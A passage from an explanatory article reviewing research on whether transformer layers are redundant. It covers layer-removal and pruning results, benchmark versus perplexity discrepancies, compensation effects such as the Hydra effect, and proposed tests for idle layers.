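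This explanation is limited because the alignment covers only about as many directions as there are classes (ten for CIFAR-10). The networks were also trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which strengthens the effect. The experiments didn't include swapping blocks, and doing so in the same eight-block networks would show whether more aligned networks tolerate swaps better.

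Aubry and colleagues applied a similar measurement to transformers and found aligned directions in trained language models but not in untrained ones. Untrained models also have skip connections, so the alignment must depend on training and not on skip connections alone.

They also found that models with stronger alignment score higher on benchmarks (R² = 0.8), and that alignment correlates with the scores more strongly than model size, depth or width does. Alignment may improve performance, or better training may produce both stronger alignment and higher scores. For their vision transformers, R² is 0.93, but the data points are checkpoints from three training runs, and almost anything that increases steadily during training would correlate with accuracy.

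Transformers seem to lack one part of the pattern in image networks, since Fernando and Guitchounts found that a layer's leading input and output directions barely overlap in Llama 3.1 8B. If different layers in such a model also have similar input directions and similar output directions, as Aubry and colleagues' results suggest, then they read from one common set of directions and write mostly to another. This resembles the four-number example above, where one layer's output doesn't disturb the others because they don't read it. But both measurements emphasize the strongest directions, so layers could still pass information through weaker ones, or through attention to what an earlier layer wrote at another token.

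## Does surviving removal mean a layer does nothing?

If a model scores almost as well without a layer, it is tempting to conclude that the layer does nothing. The argument goes:

1. The score barely changes when the layer is missing.
2. If the layer did anything useful, the score would fall.
3. So the layer does nothing useful.

A layer can do something useful even if a model still scores well without it. Some scores stay level while the model gets much worse at other things, and other layers can sometimes make up for the missing one. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that language models gain little from their later layers.

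### What averages hide

Whether removing a layer "barely" changes a score depends on what the score measures. Even at 95% top-1 agreement, a passage of 100 generated tokens will very probably change somewhere. That may not matter in a summary, where many wordings are equally good, but in a calculation one changed digit can make the answer wrong.

Averages also hide large but rare effects. If removing a layer raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 1,000 and has no effect on the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats and perplexity by 0.5%, so the layer looks useless.

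Replacing one layer with another can affect some prompts much more than others. In Garcia's results for GPT-2-Medium, replacing layer 6 with layer 4, or the reverse, changes the predictions by 0.042 nats on average but by 1.00 nats on the worst of 100 prompts, about 24 times as much. Removing a layer could affect prompts more evenly or less evenly.

### Exam questions, perplexity and summaries

The best-known evidence for useless layers comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. To remove n layers, they look for the run of n consecutive layers that turns the residual stream least. For the stream x before the run and y after it, they compute

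d = (1/π) · arccos( x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) )

at the last token of each text, average over many texts, and remove the run with the smallest d. This nearly always picks later layers, though not the last one. They then fine-tune the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing.

As more layers are removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stays nearly flat and then drops abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop comes after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. Llama 2 70B can lose roughly 40 of its 80 layers before this drop. Healing improves these results only modestly.

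Healing matters much more for the loss on ordinary text. Without healing, the loss reaches the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapses, but after healing it rises slowly and steadily, even with 80% of the layers removed. A healed model can therefore score at chance on MMLU and still predict text fairly well.

Conversely, removing layers can raise a model's loss without lowering its exam score. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes the layers with the lowest Block Influence. In a quantized Llama 2 7B (one that stores its weights less precisely), removing nine of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, an increase in loss of 1.6 nats per token, while accuracy on the MMLU exam went from 43.2% to 43.4%.

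For example, suppose a model gives the correct letter on an MMLU question 40% probability and the three wrong letters 20% each. A damaged model gives the correct letter 8% and the others 4% each, and spreads the remaining 80% over tokens that aren't answers. The correct letter still ranks first among the four, so the score stays the same, but the loss on that token has risen by 1.6 nats. If the damaged model had to write an answer freely, it would usually write something other than one of the four letters.

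Men and colleagues also tested the ordinary Llama 2 7B on 13 benchmarks and compared their method with LaCo, which merges similar layers. Both methods shrink the model by 27%.

| Benchmark | Intact | ShortGPT | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 26.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
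| XSum (summarizing an article) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| WSC (resolving pronouns) | 50.0 | 52.5 | 40.4 |
| CMNLI (Chinese sentence pairs) | 33.0 | 33.0 | 34.4 |

A model pruned with ShortGPT keeps nearly all of its MMLU score but loses the ability to summarize. With LaCo, the model keeps most of its summarization score on XSum but does little better than guessing on MMLU. The layers that ShortGPT removes therefore look useless if tested only on MMLU and essential if tested only on XSum.

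Men and colleagues report that a model pruned with their method keeps 86% of the intact model's average score. But the average includes WSC and CMNLI, on which the intact model scores near chance, so removing layers can hardly lower those scores. On HellaSwag, the pruned model keeps 74% of the raw score but only 61% of the margin above chance.

Summaries hold up better in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where removing about a quarter of the model lowers XSum from 23.5 to 17.6. Men and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over a long output and that larger models are more robust. (They also write that C3, a Chinese reading test, falls to nearly zero in the 7-billion-parameter models, but their own results show a drop from 43.6 to only 39.6 in Llama 2 7B.)

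Gromov and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on three further benchmarks to find out what the deeper layers do. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy stayed flat, as it had without the written reasoning. They take these results as initial evidence that deeper layers matter for reasoning and less for storing knowledge, and that long outputs alone don't explain the lower scores.

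HellaSwag is weak evidence for the claim about reasoning, because the model's answer is simply the ending to which it assigns the highest probability. This is close to measuring the loss on ordinary text, which also worsens as soon as any layers are removed. GSM8K is better evidence, and more detailed results are now available for single layers.

### Maths and generated answers

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) skipped each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in turn. They tested both models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

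A layer that matters little for one task can be nearly indispensable for another. Skipping layer 23 of the Qwen model, or layer 15 or 18 of the Llama model, lowers maths accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, no middle layer stands out, and the largest drops are only 10–30%. The same layers are critical for maths in the base models and in versions further trained to follow instructions, imitate a stronger model or solve problems by reinforcement learning.

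The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast between the tasks. A maths solution is long and its final answer must be exact, while a TriviaQA answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the response. But it can't explain why a few layers stand out from their neighbours on the maths problems, since the scoring is the same for every layer.

It is less clear that these layers perform mathematical reasoning. One sample problem asks how many hours a girl needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, the Qwen model correctly calculates that she reads 0.4 pages a minute and sets out to divide 120 by 0.4, but it gets 2,400 instead of 300 and ends up with 30 hours instead of 5. Without layer 15, the Llama model divides 20 by 8 and gets 4 instead of 2.5. Both models use the right method but get the arithmetic wrong, as Llama 2 did on the clothes problem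 with parallel layers. Two samples are weak evidence, but they suggest that these layers may handle numbers rather than the reasoning around them. Testing the models on bare calculations like 120 ÷ 0.4 would help to settle this.

Nepal and colleagues also grouped the tokens in a long prompt by the similarity of their vectors and compared the groups at each depth with those after the first layer. On maths text, the groups change most around the critical layers, while on TriviaQA text they hardly change. The researchers present this analysis as exploratory because it uses one prompt per task. It shows that the groups change at those depths, but not that this change causes the model to solve problems.

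A layer can look unnecessary or important on the same questions, depending on how the model gives its answer. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) skipped single layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only the earliest layers mattered. When the model had to generate its answer, many middle and later layers mattered too, and skipping one of them lowered accuracy substantially.

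This conflicts with the flat curve that Gromov and colleagues found for written-out reasoning on MMLU, even though Gromov's group removed many layers and Song and colleagues removed only one at a time. The 70-billion-parameter model may be more robust, as with the summaries. Part of the drop in the smaller models could also come from answers whose format the scoring program can't read. In that case, the models would have lost the ability to follow the format but not the knowledge.

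Skipping layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B is especially harmful on GSM8K, where accuracy falls by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Earlier results gave reasons to expect this for layer 6, which creates the model's massive activations, and for layer 35, which is the last layer, but those reasons don't apply to layer 23.

Some single attention heads in layer 35 are just as important, and removing any one of them lowers the score by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call them reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the last layer, so its heads can influence further steps only through the tokens the model writes. They may therefore help write out a result, for example by copying the right number, rather than work it out.

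These heads also show the risk of judging components by perplexity. Men and colleagues found that removing the last layer's attention from Llama 2 7B raises perplexity only from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing its MLP raises it to 12.35. The attention seems to do almost nothing by that measure, but anyone removing it from a model that has to do maths should test the change on GSM8K first.

### Redundant for which purpose?

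The score used to search for removable layers affects which layers look redundant. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compares two scores on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One is perplexity on web text, and the other is the model's average margin between correct and incorrect answers to 128 commonsense questions. The paper uses each score with seven search algorithms to search for the best seven or nine layers to remove.

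When the search uses perplexity, the algorithms mostly agree on removing two groups of neighbouring layers, 9–12 and 22–26 in Llama 3 8B. When it uses the answer margin, they agree much less and remove layers from all over the network. The resulting models still have similar accuracy, usually within a few points. If quite different sets of layers are about equally good to remove, it makes little sense to call any one set redundant.

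The results also contain a warning about the margin itself. After the search removes seven layers, the best margin is better than the intact model's in all three cases, although accuracy on six commonsense and reading tasks is far worse. (A more negative margin is better.)

| Model | Margin: intact | Margin: seven layers removed | Accuracy: intact | Accuracy: seven layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
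| Llama 3 8B | −0.57 | −0.89 | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.62 | −0.85 | 75.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | −1.42 | −2.41 | 74.1% | 61.0% |

The better average margin without the seven layers is not enough to show that they were harmful, because an average margin can improve while accuracy falls. Large gains on easy questions can outweigh losses elsewhere. If a model's margins on two questions go from −1 and −0.1 to −2 and +0.3, the average improves from −0.55 to −0.85, but the second answer is now wrong. The search may also have overfitted to the few questions it used.

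The paper presents its results as evidence that redundancy depends on the purpose as well as the model. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the score and the text, which switches from web pages to commonsense questions. Different text could change which layers appear redundant even with the same score. Running the perplexity search on the commonsense questions would separate the effect of the text from that of the score.

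The paper also reports that, among models chosen by perplexity, lower perplexity doesn't go with higher accuracy. The rank correlations range from −0.78 to about zero, but each compares only seven models, many of them nearly tied. For Llama 3 8B with seven layers removed, six of the seven models have an average perplexity between 19.3 and 19.9, so their ranking means little.

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) finds a similar disagreement using two other criteria for choosing which layers to remove. Block Influence selects late layers, starting with 27, 26, 25 and 28. The other criterion selects layers that neither amplify nor shrink disturbances much, and these are mostly in the middle. Removing the middle layers gives better perplexity, but removing the late ones apparently preserves task performance better.

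Choosing layers carefully still matters a lot for either purpose. In the same paper, three attempts at removing random layers from Mistral gave perplexities ranging from 8.7 to 134.7.

### When other layers compensate

Removing a layer could leave a model's score intact even if the layer normally contributes, because the rest of the network may change what it does when the layer is gone. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how language models recall facts and found that when they removed one attention component, an attention component in another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so the effect doesn't require training with missing parts.

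McGrath and colleagues describe a second effect, in which late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token. This can also reduce how much the score drops when a component is removed. Suppose an attention component adds 3 to the score of "Paris", other components add 5, and a late MLP then cancels half of the total, leaving 4. Without the attention component, the total is 5 and the final score is 2.5, so the loss is 1.5 rather than 3. The MLP halves the total in both cases, so it doesn't need to detect that something is missing.

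The final normalization can have a similar effect. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 3 in the direction that favours "Paris" and 4 in a perpendicular direction, so its length is 5. After normalization, the component towards "Paris" is 3/5, or 0.60. If a removed layer had supplied 1 of the 3, dividing by the old length would give 0.40. But removing the layer also shortens the stream to about 4.47, so normalization gives 0.45 instead, which restores about a quarter of the loss.

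*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies how later changes like these alter the total effect of removing a component. Because of these changes, the total effect is the wrong measure of what a component contributes in the intact model. Its direct effect is also needed, which is calculated by subtracting the component's own update from the final residual stream and leaving everything else unchanged. The difference between the direct and total effects shows how much the later layers repaired or worsened the damage.

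Compensation probably doesn't explain most of the tolerance for missing layers. McGrath and colleagues found that only a few later layers respond much when one layer is removed. Tao and colleagues found no sign in Pythia-160M that later layers repair the specific missing update. The two results are compatible because McGrath and colleagues removed attention components and studied factual recall, while Tao and colleagues removed whole layers of a small model and used more general text. Compensation may be strong for particular facts but weak on average.

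Duplication also differs from compensation, in which the remaining layers change their behaviour after a removal. If two layers both push the model towards "Paris", it can still answer "Paris" without one of them, even if the other behaves as before.

### The case that later layers do little

Although removal experiments can't show that a layer is idle, several kinds of evidence suggest that models use their later layers poorly.

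Csordás and colleagues make the most direct case. They found that later layers contribute less to the residual stream. They also found no evidence that models use more layers to combine intermediate results when a question requires more steps of inference, as they should if they used depth well. When they mapped the layers of models of different depths onto one another, layers at the same relative depth matched best. A deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds of computation at the end.

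If an 80-layer model takes 80 small steps where a 40-layer model takes 40 larger ones, each step matters less, which would explain why removing one layer from a large model does little harm. But the steps still add up, so the small effect of removing a layer is evidence that the layers are inefficient, not that any of them does nothing. Csordás and colleagues also note that deeper models perform better, though with diminishing returns.

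The paper's abstract states that skipping layers in the second half has much less effect on later computations and on predictions. This appears to conflict with the paper's measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping a late layer affected predictions about as much as skipping an early one. The two are consistent if the abstract means predictions at later tokens, which a late layer has fewer opportunities to influence.

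*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeats part of this analysis on models trained on protein sequences. In the ESM2 family, skipping later layers affects the remaining computation less than skipping early ones, and in the 15-billion-parameter model this weaker effect extends across much of the second half. The pattern is less clear in ESM3, where skipping layers in the first half also has relatively little effect. Part of this trend is unavoidable, because a layer near the end has few layers after it to affect. A layer can also be important for the final prediction without affecting any other layer.

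There is also a theoretical reason to expect later layers to change the residual stream less. In models that normalize the input to each component, the stream grows with depth, while the updates stay about the same size. Men and colleagues derive this for a newly initialized model, where the stream's length grows roughly as the square root of the number of layers. Later updates therefore change the stream's direction less. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) uses the same kind of growth to explain why Gromov and colleagues could remove so many deep layers from Llama 2 70B.

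However, this argument doesn't show that late updates contribute less to the final result. If the final sum contains 80 perpendicular updates of length 1, the fourth and the seventy-fifth contribute equally, and removing either leaves a direct error of length 1. The fourth matters more only because 76 later layers can use it. The argument therefore explains why similarity scores such as Block Influence favour removing late layers, but not why removing them would be harmless.

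Gromov and colleagues' simplest experiment gives stronger support. They removed the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything first. Before healing, removing even a few layers this way badly damaged Llama 2 70B. After healing, the model did nearly as well on MMLU and BoolQ as it did with their more careful method. Relatively little training was enough for the model to do without the missing layers on these tests, so the knowledge the tests require can't have been only in those layers. But the damage before healing shows that the trained model was using them.

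The components most likely to do nothing are smaller than a layer. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed individual attention heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing heads that direct most of their attention to the first token, the attention sink, caused almost no loss of accuracy, probably because the sink's vector is practically the same in every prompt. These heads are concentrated in the deeper layers.

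Even a head that attends mainly to the sink on most text may become active on text containing the pattern it responds to. The experiment also removed only one head at a time, so it doesn't show how much worse the model would perform with all of them removed.

### Tests for an idle layer

Suppose that skipping layer A has almost no effect on the average score. There are at least four possible reasons. A may be idle. Another layer, B, may duplicate its work. B may compensate only when A is missing. Or the model may need A so rarely that the average hides it. Three further measurements can tell these apart:

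- Look at the damage on every token instead of the average, using text from many kinds of task.
- Skip A again, but give B's position the update that B produced in the intact model. This prevents B from responding to A's absence.
- Skip A and B together, and compare the damage with the sum of the two separate skips.

| Layer A is | Damage on the worst tokens | With B's update held fixed | With A and B both skipped |
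|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Almost none | Almost none | The same as skipping B alone |
| Duplicated by B | Small | Still small | Far more than the sum |
| Compensated for by B | Small | Large | Probably more than the sum |
| Rarely needed | Large | Large on the same few tokens | About the sum |

The second measurement distinguishes duplication from compensation by holding a layer's update fixed at its value in the intact model. This changes nothing if the layer is a duplicate, because it already does its share in the intact model. If the layer compensates by changing its update, holding the update fixed prevents that and reveals the damage from the removal. The experimenter can also hold the final normalization fixed by keeping the scale it used in the intact model.

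Joint skips need a control, because removing ordinary layers together already does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. If A and B share the same work, the excess damage from skipping both should be well above the excess for other pairs whose layers do equally little harm when skipped alone. Finding B isn't difficult if only two layers are involved, since a 32-layer model has just 496 pairs. If three or four layers share the work, skipping any two may still look harmless, and the search gets much longer.

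Telling an idle layer from a rarely needed one is harder, because it depends on how much text the experimenter tests. If none of N tokens shows a large effect, the true rate is probably below 3/N, at 95% confidence and assuming the tokens are independent. Tao and colleagues used 4,608 predictions for each layer, which could rule out a large effect that occurs more than about once in 1,500 tokens. Testing a million tokens would lower the limit to three in a million, but only for text of the same kind, and a million tokens of ordinary prose may not contain any long division.
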